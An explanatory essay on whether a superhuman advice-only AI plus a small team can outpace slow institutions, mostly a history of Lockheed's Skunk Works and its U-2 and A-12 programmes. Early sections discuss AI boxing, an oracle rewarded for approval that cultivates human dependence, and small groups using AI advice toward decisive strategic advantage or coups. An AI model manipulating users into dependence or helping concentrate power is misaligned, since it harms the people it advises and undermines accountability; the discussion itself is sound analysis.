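# Can a Superhuman Adviser and a Small Elite Team Get Around Slow Institutions?

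## An adviser that cannot act, and the argument for small teams

An adviser, or oracle, is an AI system that answers questions and proposes plans but takes no action itself, such as sending emails, hiring people or moving money. Its advice has effects only when somebody acts on it. The sponsor is the person or organisation that controls the adviser and wants the advice carried out, such as a company, a ministry or a rich individual. If the adviser is very good, the sponsor eventually reaches the execution limit, the point at which the people and organisations carrying out a plan limit the results more than the plan's quality does. A better plan then changes little. The sponsor needs faster execution, which large organisations seldom provide, so it may turn instead to a small hand-picked team, outside contractors or goods bought on the open market.

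The oracle began as a safety proposal, on the reasoning that a powerful system with no means of acting could do little harm even if its aims were bad. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). According to *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), they argued that isolation guarantees little when the system's aims differ from its users'. Bostrom, a philosopher, later listed the oracle as one of four types of advanced AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, a chapter summary for an online reading group on the book, describes the others. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, a sovereign pursues long-range objectives on its own, and a tool need not pursue goals at all. Bostrom thought that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they differ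 little in what they can ultimately achieve. For example, an owner who would not trust a genie to build something could ask an oracle for the blueprints instead.

He also noted that people might misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended. The argument for small teams assumes such an adviser, one that is honest, competent and willing, and concerns only what happens after it answers. The adviser might not be willing, though, because developers could build advisers that refuse to serve a politician's narrow self-interest, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out. The paper also warns that if only a small group has such advice, the rest of society may find it hard to hold that group accountable.

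*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, sets a high bar for superintelligence. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. Anyone using it as an adviser could draw on roughly the brainpower of a whole research field or a large corporation.

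### Why the advice-only case still matters

Few leading developers now aim to build an AI that only advises. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on agents, meaning systems that plan and act by themselves. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results by 2026 includes the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and the autonomous discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. Agents are commercially attractive because a system that waits for human approval can go no faster than the people who give it. In some businesses, such as high-frequency trading, that delay alone is enough to lose to competitors.

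The advice-only design still has defenders. Bengio's team proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals. Steve Byrnes's older post *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* argued that an advice-only rule would be easier to enforce. Outside auditors could check a rule that a general AI may do nothing except put pixels on a screen, whereas a rule about how much an agent may do is vague from the start. Readers replied that a human who is technically in the loop may make little difference, and Byrnes has since written that the post no longer reflects his thinking.

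Another, simpler reason to study the pure adviser is that it isolates the problem of execution, which agents only partly solve. Even a sponsor who owns an agent faces this problem in work that can't be done on a computer. An agent can write the software and place the orders, but it cannot sign a building permit on the authority's behalf or make concrete set sooner.

People disagree about whether advice that is reliably followed already amounts to agency. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice as a number, ε, from 0 (a sealed oracle) to 1 ("a direct agent acting through the human"). The adviser's own messages can push ε upward. Bengio and colleagues concede that their Scientist AI becomes an agent once somebody keeps asking it what to do next and feeds back the results. One critic thought the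 line between adviser and agent was too sharp, since a program that rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest.

In Oberman's model, the quick, obedient team that a sponsor wants has ε close to 1, so part of its speed comes from giving up the habit of overruling the adviser. The sponsor also cannot count on the team's reliance staying fixed. In Oberman's worked example, an oracle rewarded for approval does best by simply answering when a session lasts fifteen rounds, but by cultivating dependence when it lasts sixteen.

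### Why large institutions are slow

Most of the delay in a large institution comes from steps that exist for good reasons. A plan that needs money waits for the budget, and that wait can last most of a year if the organisation sets its budget annually. If the plan needs equipment, the buyer has to write a specification, invite bids, compare them and deal with complaints from the losers, all of which guards against theft and favouritism. Then the lawyers, the safety officers, the finance department and the managers whose staff would have to move all review the plan, and any of them can reject it. If ten offices review a plan one after another and each takes two weeks, twenty weeks pass before work starts. If each office independently approves nine plans in ten, only about one plan in three gets through all ten (0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35). A better plan may win over a few more reviewers,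 but the reviews would still take twenty weeks.

### The four premises

The workaround argument claims that a sponsor can escape all this. It has four premises:

1. The adviser can do the planning and design that large organisations partly exist to do.
2. A small team or contractors can do what remains, or the sponsor can buy it.
3. These routes avoid institutional delay.
4. What they deliver is enough for the sponsor's goal, which at the limit is a decisive strategic advantage.

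The first premise is the strongest. Genewein and colleagues illustrate why with an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. If artificial researchers were as good as human ones, running 20 times as many copies might take hours, if other computing work were pushed aside, or weeks, if the owner had to install new machines. But Genewein and colleagues apply this only to the cognitive part of research, which matters for the second premise. Advice can replace thinking work but not doing work, which needs hands, materials, tests, permission or elapsed time, and adding 20 times as many artificial researchers does not automatically provide 20 times as many laboratories.

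Some critics doubt the first premise too. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, the former US intelligence official Joel Brenner (2026) argues from past intelligence failures and the general limits of prediction that missing data and the openness of the future will constrain any machine's strategic forecasts. One of his examples also bears on execution. In 1973 Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to. Better information was available, but he did not act on it. A small team's sponsor can likewise be a bottleneck by disregarding good advice, and replacing a ministry with a team of twelve does not prevent that.

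The third premise depends on whose rules cause the delay. A company can exempt a team from its own paperwork, but not from aviation regulations, customs checks or a supplier's waiting list. The time a workaround saves therefore depends on how much of the delay was internal, which varies greatly between, say, writing software and testing a drug.

We cannot judge the fourth premise until we know the sponsor's goal. A sponsor who wants one good medicine needs far less than one who wants a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another summary from the same reading group, explains that in his account a project gains such an advantage if the gap between its capabilities and everyone else's becomes wide enough, and that a faster rise in AI capability makes a wide gap more likely. According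 to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may require much more than the power to destroy.

Bostrom also distinguished the size of the group that works on a project from the size of the group that controls it, and people who make the workaround argument often confuse the two. A handful of people might control a project that employs a hundred thousand, but the project would still have a large institution's delays. The argument therefore holds only if the workforce can be small as well.

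Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, contributed a dissent to Grace's page. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition, because a technology is worth more to its owner the more widely it is deployed. Unless its lead is enormous, he argued, a small group that keeps its invention to itself will do research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would amount to ten trillion dollars' worth of work a year, which he still called a modest fraction of total output. By his figures, a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. One reader answered that a project need not match the whole economy if it picks the right part of it. That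 is a fair reply, but Christiano's figures still indicate how much the fourth premise must assume in the extreme case. They also assume that the lead takes the form of higher productivity. The literature on AI-enabled coups concerns a different path, in which a few people use AI to seize a state through its existing armies and offices.

### Five ways a job can grow

A workaround that succeeds once may fail when the job gets bigger. To scale, it must keep its advantage over the large institution as the job grows, and jobs grow in five ways.

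A project can grow because its design gets harder, as when a sponsor moves on from a better pump to a new kind of reactor. Advice helps most with this kind of growth, although Genewein and colleagues note that confirming a new idea still takes physical tests, and chemical reactions take time. The project can also need more teams at once, so that the sponsor must find fifty groups of exceptional people instead of one and keep them from getting in each other's way. Quantity can grow, as when a laboratory that has made one working dose must make a billion. The job can also reach deeper into institutions. If the aim is to change how a tax authority works, dealing with the people who hold vetoes is the task itself.

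Finally, opposition can make the job take longer. Advice then loses value because it changes the situation it describes, which *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* calls performativity. Carrying an umbrella will not keep the rain away, as Brenner puts it, but governments and firms react to one another's moves. A rival who sees the first step of a plan can make the remaining steps obsolete, and the sponsor then has to ask the adviser for a new plan and get it carried out too.

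Scaling up a single medicine is mostly a matter of making more of it, but world domination probably requires growth in all five directions at once. One brilliant prototype is therefore weak evidence that a sponsor could achieve world domination.

### "The Oracle's Gift"

Karthik Tadepalli's short story "The Oracle's Gift" (2025) shows how differently two jobs can go with the same adviser. It was posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In the story, the leading scholar of a medieval kingdom becomes an oracle who knows everything. The king puts him under house arrest for his own protection and admits only vetted visitors. One of them, an ambitious merchant, asks for a medicine against a common and deadly disease. The oracle tells him which ingredients to collect and how to process them. The medicine works, and the merchant grows rich. Doctors come to learn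 the secret, but most leave baffled by talk of "germs" and "proteins", and a few stay as students.

The merchant then grows more ambitious and wants palaces in the sky, farms that need neither people nor animals to work them, and horses that can cross the kingdom in a day. He hires thousands of artificers to build a city of the future to the oracle's instructions. Tadepalli gives the project two endings. In the first, parts made in spring have decayed by autumn, so the artificers must keep coming back for fresh advice. Workers leave, and each replacement inherits a half-built machine that takes years to understand. After decades of this, the oracle dies. The merchant offers a fortune to any student who can finish the work, but even the best would need decades more, and the merchant dies too. Scholars study the ruins and learn a little.

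In the second ending, the artificers finish the city, but nobody who lives there understands it. The oracle leaves maintenance manuals, and a guild trains on them and argues over the ambiguous passages. Over generations, the manuals become scripture and the guild becomes a church. The city runs for many lifetimes without changing.

A reader objected that both endings treat the city as all or nothing. Many of its components would be useful by themselves, as the tonic was, and would spread and raise living standards in the ordinary way. An oracle might also find it easier to teach the basic theory than to dictate the design of every device, and people would then understand more. The objection is a good one, and it supports the workaround argument, because a sponsor with a superhuman adviser and a few capable people could do a lot of good, or make a lot of money, without finishing a city.

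But the objection works by swapping one kind of job for another. Once the merchant has the recipe for the tonic, each bottle works without the oracle, and a bottle that somebody drinks needs no repairs. People must keep maintaining the city, which limits its size. Suppose the artificers can make 5,000 parts a year and each part lasts six months. The city will never have more than about 2,500 working parts, because at that size every new part replaces one that has failed. Staff turnover has the same effect. If a newcomer needs two years to understand the machine and leaves after three, then at any moment two thirds of the workforce is still learning.

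A better adviser can raise that ceiling by designing parts that last longer or machines that are easier to learn, as a defender of small teams can fairly point out. But there is still a ceiling, and a small team starts much closer to it than a large one. Many real projects are also both kinds of job. Skunk Works, the small design shop inside the aircraft maker Lockheed, is the usual example of a team that worked faster than its institution. It produced aircraft, and an air force needs mechanics, spare parts and trained crews for as long as it flies them.

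## Lockheed's Skunk Works: how it avoided delay, and where the method strained

The third premise of the workaround argument, that small teams avoid institutional delay, relies most on the example of Lockheed's Skunk Works. In 1943 Lockheed let one of its engineers, Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, run a small shop by his own rules. Over the next twenty-five years the shop built a jet fighter and two spy planes that made it so famous that people now call such teams skunkworks.

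A skunkworks is a small, largely autonomous team inside or beside a large organisation, exempt from its normal procedures. A start-up is also small and quick, but because it has no parent organisation, it needs no exemption and can't draw on a parent's engineers, workshops or credit. A crisis team, such as the group a hospital assembles during an outbreak, is exempt only until the emergency ends. Bootlegging is the management term for work that employees do on their own ideas without permission. Bootleggers quietly break rules that a skunkworks is allowed to ignore. The difference matters once the work gets expensive, because bootleggers have to explain why they need equipment such as a wind tunnel.

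A team can fit more than one description, and Lockheed's also began as a crisis team. According to Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works Legacy*, the US Army asked the company in June 1943 for a jet fighter to match the ones Germany was building. Johnson's group worked in a rented circus tent because the wartime factory had no room. It designed and built the prototype, the XP-80, in 143 days, a week less than the Army had allowed. The formal contract arrived on 16 October, four months after work had started. This is the company's own account, and it leaves out that the prototype's engine came from Britain.

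### Fourteen rules

Johnson later wrote down his method as 14 rules. NASA's *Unlimited Horizons*, a history of the U-2 spy plane, prints them in full. The rules fall into five groups, with Johnson's numbers in brackets.

| What the rules do | The rules |
|---|---|
| Cut the number of people | Keep the project office small on the customer's side as well as the contractor's (2). Use 10 to 25 per cent of the usual staff (3). Reward good work with pay that does not depend on how many people someone supervises (14). |
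| Shorten the line to the top | Give the manager almost complete control, reporting to a division president or higher (1). Let the contractor take charge of getting good bids from suppliers (7). Let it test its own aircraft in flight (9). |
| Reduce paperwork | Use simple drawings that are easy to change (4). Ask for few reports, but record important work thoroughly (5). Do not inspect the same thing twice (8). Settle the specification before the contract, and list the military standards the team will knowingly not meet (10). |
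| Keep outsiders away | Control access to the project and its people strictly (13). |
| Build trust with the customer | Review costs every month, including the forecast to the end (6). Pay the contractor on time (11). Keep the two project teams in daily contact (12). |

Rule 3 saves wages and also reduces the number of pairs of engineers who may need to consult each other, from 4,950 in a team of a hundred to 190 in a team of twenty. The rules on inspection and specifications are meant to reduce the delay that builds up when one office after another reviews a plan. Johnson arranged to have fewer reviewers rather than trying to make them faster. Under rule 10, he got the customer to agree in writing, before work began, which standards the team could skip.

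At least half of the rules need the customer's consent. A contractor can simplify its drawings, but it cannot decide how many officials the customer assigns, how promptly the customer pays, or whether the customer's inspectors repeat checks the contractor has already done. NASA concludes that any manufacturer can adopt the method if its leadership and the customer both agree to the rules, and that otherwise the method will not work.

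### Eight months to the first U-2

In the early 1950s American officials knew little about Soviet bombers and missiles, and they wanted to photograph them from above the reach of Soviet fighters. In May 1954 Lockheed sent the Air Force an unsolicited design for a light jet with long, glider-like wings that could cruise at 70,000 feet. The Air Force rejected it within three weeks because it preferred designs from other manufacturers, one of which had two engines and armour.

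A panel of scientists led by Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, then took the design to President Eisenhower, bypassing Allen Dulles, the reluctant director of the CIA. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the agency's own history of the programme, cites the memoirs of James Killian, who was at the meeting. Killian recalled that Eisenhower approved the aircraft on condition that it be handled unconventionally, so that neither the Defense Department's bureaucracy nor rivalry between the armed services could delay it. Formal authorisation followed on 24 November 1954.

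Two days later Johnson called five engineers into his office and told them they were about to build a spy plane in eight months. According to Smithsonian magazine's *That New Black Magic*, he warned them the next eighteen months to two years would have to be a blank on their résumés. They started on the Monday, and by the end of that week he had a team of 25. The number of engineers later reached about 50. The working week soon rose from 45 hours to 65.

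Lockheed did not yet have a contract. The CIA signed a short letter contract on 22 December 1954 and the full one on 2 March 1955, and the company ran short of cash in between. A 1949 law let the CIA's director, alone among government officials, commit federal money without vouchers, the paperwork that lets auditors follow a payment. On 21 February Richard Bissell, the economist who ran the project for the agency, wrote a cheque for $1.25 million and posted it to Johnson's home, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research group that obtained a fuller version of the CIA history.

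Johnson put his engineers and draftsmen within 50 feet of the assembly line. When a part would not fit, the engineers called the mechanics over to the drafting table, worked out a change together and pencilled it onto the drawing. Pedlow and Welzenbach say the engineers could generally correct a design in hours, while other firms took days or weeks. The CIA's specification was only 35 pages long. It told Lockheed what the aircraft had to do, such as how high it must fly, and left out the Air Force's usual technical specifications for how to build it.

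Johnson simplified the aircraft as well as the organisation. He designed it to withstand only 2.5 times the force of gravity, which is normal for a transport plane but far too low for a fighter. He bolted the wings to the sides of the body, as glider makers do, and took the pilot's seat and control yoke from the P-38, a Second World War fighter.

Lockheed had the first U-2 ready on 25 July 1955, less than eight months after the go-ahead. The aircraft left the ground by accident during a taxi test on 1 August. It made its first planned flight on 4 August and its official first flight, in front of visitors, on 8 August, so accounts differ on the date of the first flight. The contract was for 20 aircraft at $22.5 million. Lockheed built them for $18,977,597, including $1.9 million in profit, or less than $1 million each. NASA's timeline puts the contract for the same 20 airframes at $54 million,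 but the CIA historians' lower figure is better documented because they had full access to the agency's records.

The low price covered only the airframes, and fast development had drawbacks. In 1956, three U-2s crashed and killed their pilots, and Pedlow and Welzenbach write that people on the project suspected the life-support equipment in several of the early crashes. The aircraft was also fragile. Near its ceiling, the slowest speed at which it could fly was only about seven miles an hour below the fastest it could withstand. The tradeoff was excellent for a sponsor who wanted photographs of Soviet airfields within two years, but an airline would not have accepted it.

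### What the team did not have to supply

A few dozen engineers did build the U-2's airframe in eight months, but most of the rest of the plane came from elsewhere. Its engine, the Pratt & Whitney J57, was already in production for bombers, tankers and fighters. Air Force officials agreed to divert some to the project because a separate order might have given the secret away. But the Air Force had already claimed the whole output of the version Johnson wanted, so the first U-2s flew with a heavier one that gave about a fifth less thrust. It tended to cut out above 57,000 feet, and pilots had to descend towards the Soviet fighters to restart it. The version Johnson wanted arrived in 1956.

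Johnson staffed his team with engineers from other Lockheed projects, and he couldn't tell their supervisors why. Lockheed had already recruited and trained them, and it absorbed any delays their departure caused elsewhere, but the price of a U-2 doesn't include those costs.

The Air Force selected and trained the pilots, forecast the weather and plotted the missions. Bissell later joked that the Air Force held 49 per cent of the common stock. Ordinary jet fuel would have boiled away at 70,000 feet, so Shell made a special kind, partly from ingredients it normally put into fly spray, and the country ran short of fly spray that summer. A Massachusetts company developed the suits that kept the pilots' blood from boiling.

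A computer did some of the design work on the cameras. James Baker, a Harvard optics expert, knew that a completely new camera would take almost a year, so for the first flights he and his partners adapted a model that the Air Force already used. Meanwhile he designed better lenses with a computer program that traced rays of light through the glass. The program let him finish the calculations for one very long lens in 16 days, work that would once have taken years. When engineers flew the finished camera in January 1957, it proved too sensitive to the aircraft's vibration and too hard to aim, and they shelved it. Faster calculation had let them test the camera sooner, but only a flight could reveal these problems. Another of Baker's designs became the standard camera for high-altitude photography.

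### Exemption

The U-2 supports the third premise because the team avoided a great deal of delay. Johnson's skill was only part of the reason. Authorities at every level also exempted the project from rules that still bound everyone else. Eisenhower overrode the Air Force's rejection and kept the project out of the Defense Department. The CIA's director could pay without vouchers. When the Air Force later tried to take control of the flights, Eisenhower settled the dispute in the CIA's favour.

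Johnson also had to win over his own company. In November 1954 Lockheed's senior managers, who had other contracts to fulfil, sent him to Washington with instructions not to commit to anything. An Air Force official told him that he was in effect being drafted. Johnson, who wanted the job anyway, used the remark to persuade his superiors. *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works*, an essay on Johnson as a manager, credits the results partly to the trust that Lockheed's leaders and the funders in Washington had in him.

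A sponsor without such a patron would lack the most important part of the method. It could copy the drawing system and the 50-foot rule, and its adviser might design a better wing than Johnson's, but it would still have to wait behind the Air Force for engines, account for its spending and find an airfield where nobody asked questions. Superhuman advice might help the sponsor find a patron and argue its case, as Land's panel did, but the patron could refuse, and any exemption would end when the patron withdrew support. Eisenhower stopped all U-2 flights over the Soviet Union in 1960, after a missile brought one down.

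Defenders of small teams can reply that most sponsors do not want a spy plane, and that the owner of a software company can exempt a team with a single email. That exemption covers only delays that the company itself causes. For the U-2, the government was the customer, engine supplier and airspace regulator, and it wanted the project to succeed in all these roles.

### The A-12, by the same method

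After the U-2, the same people took on a harder spy plane. The CIA had expected the U-2 to fly safely over the Soviet Union for two years at most, and Soviet radar tracked it from its first mission. From 1958 Lockheed and its rival Convair competed to design a successor that would fly at more than three times the speed of sound. Convair's final design was harder to see on radar, but Lockheed won because its design performed slightly better and cost less, and because it had delivered the U-2 on time, whereas Convair had run late and over budget on a bomber. Johnson's log, quoted in *Archangel*, the CIA's short history of the aircraft (Robarge, 2012), records that he accepted on condition that the CIA do business exactly as it had on the U-2, and that Bissell told him he would have it no other way.

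The contractor, chief designer, customer and method were therefore the same, which makes this close to a controlled comparison.

| | U-2 | A-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Go-ahead | November 1954 | January 1960 |
| First delivery promised | July 1955 | May 1961, then August 1961 |
| Official first flight | 8 August 1955 | 30 April 1962 |
| Price at the outset | $22.5 million for 20 | $96.6 million for 12 |
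| Later price | $19.0 million for 20 | $161.2 million for 10 |
| Engine | Already in production | Left over from a cancelled Navy aircraft, and needing major changes |

By October 1961 the A-12 had cost $136 million and no aircraft had left the factory. The project's managers then cut the order from 12 to 10, and the expected price of each aircraft doubled, from about $8 million to about $16 million. In the autumn of 1963 presidential advisers worried that Lockheed had received a $700 million head start over other manufacturers in supersonic technology. That figure is not comparable with the original quotation for 12 aircraft, because by then the Air Force had ordered its own versions, including 31 of the reconnaissance aircraft that became the SR-71.

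The A-12 flew so fast that friction with the air heated most of its skin to more than 500 degrees Fahrenheit. Aluminium would not survive that and steel was too heavy, so Lockheed chose a titanium alloy, some of which the government had to buy covertly from the Soviet Union. Few people had worked with the metal on this scale. Early on, the supplier's titanium was so poor that Lockheed rejected 80 per cent of it by Pedlow and Welzenbach's account and 95 per cent by Robarge's. Ordinary drills broke on it. Panels spot-welded in summer failed within weeks, while those welded in winter lasted indefinitely. Engineers eventually traced the difference to chlorine that Burbank added to its water in summer to kill algae. Bolt heads fell off in the heat because cadmium-plated wrenches had left traces of cadmium on them, and staff had to search hundreds of toolboxes to remove the wrenches.

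An adviser probably could not have predicted all this from a desk. A very good one might have warned about cadmium, if the relevant chemistry was already known, but it would have had much more trouble knowing what was in Burbank's water in July. Once the panels began to fail, though, it might have found the cause far sooner than the engineers did.

Parts from other companies also came late. The J58 engine had to run under conditions no jet engine had met before. Pratt & Whitney fell so far behind that the first A-12 flew with a weaker substitute, and the aircraft did not reach three times the speed of sound until July 1963. In mid-1961 the engine's cost overruns had nearly stopped the programme. Bissell kept it going by persuading the Navy to contribute $38 million left over at the end of its financial year, on the suggestion that the engine might suit future Navy aircraft, though none ever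 used it. Another supplier spent three years and $2 million on a camera window that would not distort the picture with one side at 550 degrees and the other at 150.

Johnson's rule of keeping outsiders away made the titanium supply problems worse. Because the project was secret, the titanium company did not know at first what its metal was for. The problems ended only in 1961, when its officials learned about the aircraft and its priority. Keeping outsiders away protects a team from interference, but it also prevents suppliers from understanding why an order matters, and this team depended heavily on suppliers.

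The project also grew large. In the spring of 1959 the Skunk Works had a crew of 50 working on a full-size model for radar tests. By the end of the test programme more than 1,800 people lived at the test site in Nevada. At the peak of production in the mid-1960s nearly 8,000 workers were building about one A-12 or related aircraft a month, each essentially handmade.

By 1965 the wiring was failing, and CIA officials blamed careless maintenance by Lockheed's staff as well as the heat. After the agency's project manager confronted him that August, Johnson went to the test site and took charge. In his log, he attributed a third of the problems to "bum engineering" and wrote that he had increased supervision in the electrical group by 500 per cent and tightened inspection. These changes got the project back on schedule, but they added the supervisors and checks that his rules were meant to avoid.

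The project still had its exemptions and high-level support, but these did not make titanium easier to weld. To move the first A-12 to Nevada as a 35-foot-wide trailer load, the project had road signs taken down, trees trimmed and roadbanks levelled, and the highway patrols of two states provided an escort. When a later load scraped a Greyhound bus, the managers paid the $4,890 damage at once to avoid a court case that might reveal what was in the crate. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration personally briefed his regional chiefs on how to handle reports of unusually fast aircraft.

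The A-12 was ready for service in November 1965 and could fly at more than three times the speed of sound for over an hour. By then the Soviet Union had coupled computers to its radars and could probably have tracked it. Presidents had also become unwilling to send aircraft over Soviet territory, so the A-12 never flew the missions Lockheed had designed it for. It began operating over East Asia in May 1967, and the government retired it in 1968 after 29 missions. The Air Force's SR-71 took over its work.

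### Why the harder jobs ran late

New materials and engines best explain the A-12's trouble, since the method and most of the people were the same as before. Johnson had built the U-2 largely from technology that already worked, but he could not do that with the A-12, which needed its own fuel, lubricants and sealants.

Changed requirements contributed to the overrun, though less than one might expect. The most disruptive change, reshaping the aircraft to hide it from radar, came while the CIA was still deciding whether to buy. Johnson had to remove 1,000 pounds of weight and add 2,000 pounds of fuel to recover the altitude lost to the new shape, and he noted that the project had no performance margins left. This redesign cannot explain the overrun by itself, because it came before Lockheed signed the contract in February 1960. However, adjustments to the radar shape continued for more than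 a year afterwards, and by 1965 Johnson was also complaining about the number of extra systems the aircraft had to carry.

Weaker patronage explains little of the delay in this case. Bissell left the CIA in February 1962, after the worst delays, and Pedlow and Welzenbach found that his departure had no immediate effect. But patronage did matter later in the shop's history. Ben Rich, who succeeded Johnson in 1975, told an Air Force audience in 1990 that he did not believe the approach could be packaged as a general cure for military purchasing. He thought it could work on selected projects if the customer kept its own team small, its requirements stable and its funding steady. After Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, the once fiercely independent shop had to adjust to a new corporate culture.

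Customer oversight probably slows projects down, but by much less than Alan Brown, the chief engineer of the F-117 stealth aircraft, claimed. He recalled that the Air Force had seven people overseeing the F-117 and 130 overseeing the later F-22 fighter, and said that the times the two aircraft took to enter service were in roughly the same ratio. That ratio is nearly 19 to 1. The F-117 took about five years from the production decision to service, so the F-22 would have taken more than ninety. It actually took about fourteen, nearly three times as long as the F-117, and some of that difference arose because the F-22 was more complicated and the Air Force wanted many more of them.

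The shop's more recent record is inconclusive. In 1996 NASA chose the Skunk Works to build the X-33, an unpiloted test vehicle for a planned reusable spaceship, and expected it to fly in 1999. In November of that year, a fuel tank made from a new composite material failed in a ground test. NASA and Lockheed Martin had spent more than a billion dollars by the time NASA cancelled the project in 2001, and the X-33 never flew. The Skunk Works seems to have had the same trouble with new materials as it did on the A-12, but with a customer less willing to keep paying.

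The X-59 fits that explanation less well. NASA ordered this research aircraft from the Skunk Works in 2018, to test whether a plane can fly faster than sound without a loud boom, and hoped it would fly in 2021. It first flew on 28 October 2025, and its cost also rose, even though Lockheed Martin had used a method similar to the U-2's, taking the engine from one existing fighter and the landing gear from another. The pandemic probably explains part of the delay. The customer may explain some of it too, because a civilian agency that flies a piloted aircraft in public view cannot waive safety reviews as the CIA could in 1955.

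In July 2025 Lockheed Martin also reported a loss of about $950 million on a classified programme in its aeronautics division, which includes the Skunk Works. Secrecy now hides bad results as well as good ones, and since the company did not identify the programme, outsiders cannot tell whether the Skunk Works was responsible.

### How often skunkworks succeed

That secrecy makes the method harder to judge. NASA reports that by 2013 the shop had some 2,000 people working on more than 600 programmes, and that about 90 per cent of the work was classified. The company tells the public about the XP-80, the SR-71, the F-117 and its eight wins of the Collier Trophy, an annual American aviation prize. People who judge the method by its famous projects will overrate it because the failures are missing from the sample, an error statisticians call survivorship bias.

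Even the declassified history contains several failures. Johnson's team tried to hide the U-2 from radar by stringing wires along it on posts. Some of the wires snapped in flight and whipped the aircraft, and the rest slowed it so much that it could no longer reach its usual altitude. Lockheed's proposal for a hydrogen-powered spy plane failed to win over Land's committee. The programme for a fighter based on the A-12 ended after three aircraft, when the defence secretary cut its budget. In 1966 a Lockheed drone designed to launch from the back of an A-12 variant destroyed the aircraft carrying it and killed one of the crew. A good organisation that attempts hard things should sometimes fail, but these failures show that the U-2 was one of the Skunk Works' best results, and a sponsor should not plan on getting the same.

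The bias is worse across companies. Many firms have set up teams with their own building and their own rules, and most people could not name one that failed. Nobody keeps a register of these teams, and companies seldom publicize the ones they close, so a reliable success rate is hard to find.

*The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), by the management scholars Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman, compared 35 attempts by established businesses to launch breakthrough products. Fifteen used a separate unit with its own processes and culture, whose head still reported to the company's senior managers, and more than 90 per cent of these succeeded. Four used teams that worked outside the existing hierarchy with little support from above, and none succeeded. Attempts kept inside ordinary departments succeeded about a quarter of the time.

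The sample is small, with only four cases in one group, and the researchers sorted the cases knowing how they had turned out. A well-run company may also be better both at supporting separate units and at launching products. Still, the pattern fits the U-2. Johnson had his own building and rules, and his superiors gave him engineers, money and protection when he asked. A sponsor who cuts a brilliant team off from every institution would be repeating the arrangement of the four teams that failed.

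## What advice adds to a small team, and what it leaves undone

The workaround argument assumes that an adviser can do the planning and design that large organisations partly exist to do. No sponsor has an adviser this capable yet, so the evidence comes from calculations of where a project's time goes and from trials of weaker systems. This evidence supports the assumption fairly well for plans, designs and computer code, but less well for finished products, because people still have to check the work and make the product.

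### How much time advice can save

Suppose a share p of a project's time goes into thinking work, such as choosing a design or diagnosing a fault, and the rest into doing work. If the adviser makes the thinking work s times faster, then

new time ÷ old time = (1 − p) + p/s

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program they can share. However large s becomes, the term (1 − p) does not change, so the total time cannot fall below the time the doing work takes.

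Suppose a hypothetical project takes 240 days, about as long as Lockheed needed for the first U-2. If 40 per cent of that time is thinking work, even the best advice cannot shorten the project below the 144 days of doing work. If 90 per cent is thinking work, the minimum is 24 days.

| Thinking work | Days if p = 0.4 | Days if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| At the old speed | 240 | 240 |
| Twice as fast | 192 | 132 |
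| 10 times as fast | 154 | 46 |
| 100 times as fast | 145 | 26 |
| Instant | 144 | 24 |

In the first project, a tenfold speed-up brings the total to within ten days of the shortest possible time, so the sponsor would hardly notice the difference between a very good adviser and a perfect one. In the second, replacing the very good adviser with a perfect one roughly halves the remaining time.

The formula treats the doing work as fixed, but good advice can also reduce it. Suppose the 144 days include six rounds of prototype tests at 20 days each. An adviser whose designs pass after two rounds saves 80 days, and the project could take as little as 64. Kelly Johnson did something similar without AI when he took the U-2's seat and control yoke from an existing fighter, which left his team fewer parts to develop. Savings like these lower the minimum project time, sometimes by a lot, but the last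 round of tests still takes 20 days.

Advice can also add doing work, because somebody has to read the adviser's plans, check them and turn them into instructions. If new plans arrive every hour, reading them may take longer than planning used to. The formula also assumes that people freed from thinking work can move straight to the remaining work, but an engineer who used to calculate the loads on a wing may not be able to rivet one.

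### Software as the favourable case

If a sponsor asks for a bridge, the adviser can only describe it and people then have to build it, but if the sponsor asks for a program, the adviser can supply the program itself. Computers can copy, run and test a program at almost no cost, so p can come close to 1.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a case like this. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript outside a web browser. He wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves at the right moment, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. The language Rust prevents many of these mistakes automatically. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to translate it by hand, during which they could not fix bugs or add features. He says his team would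 never have done it.

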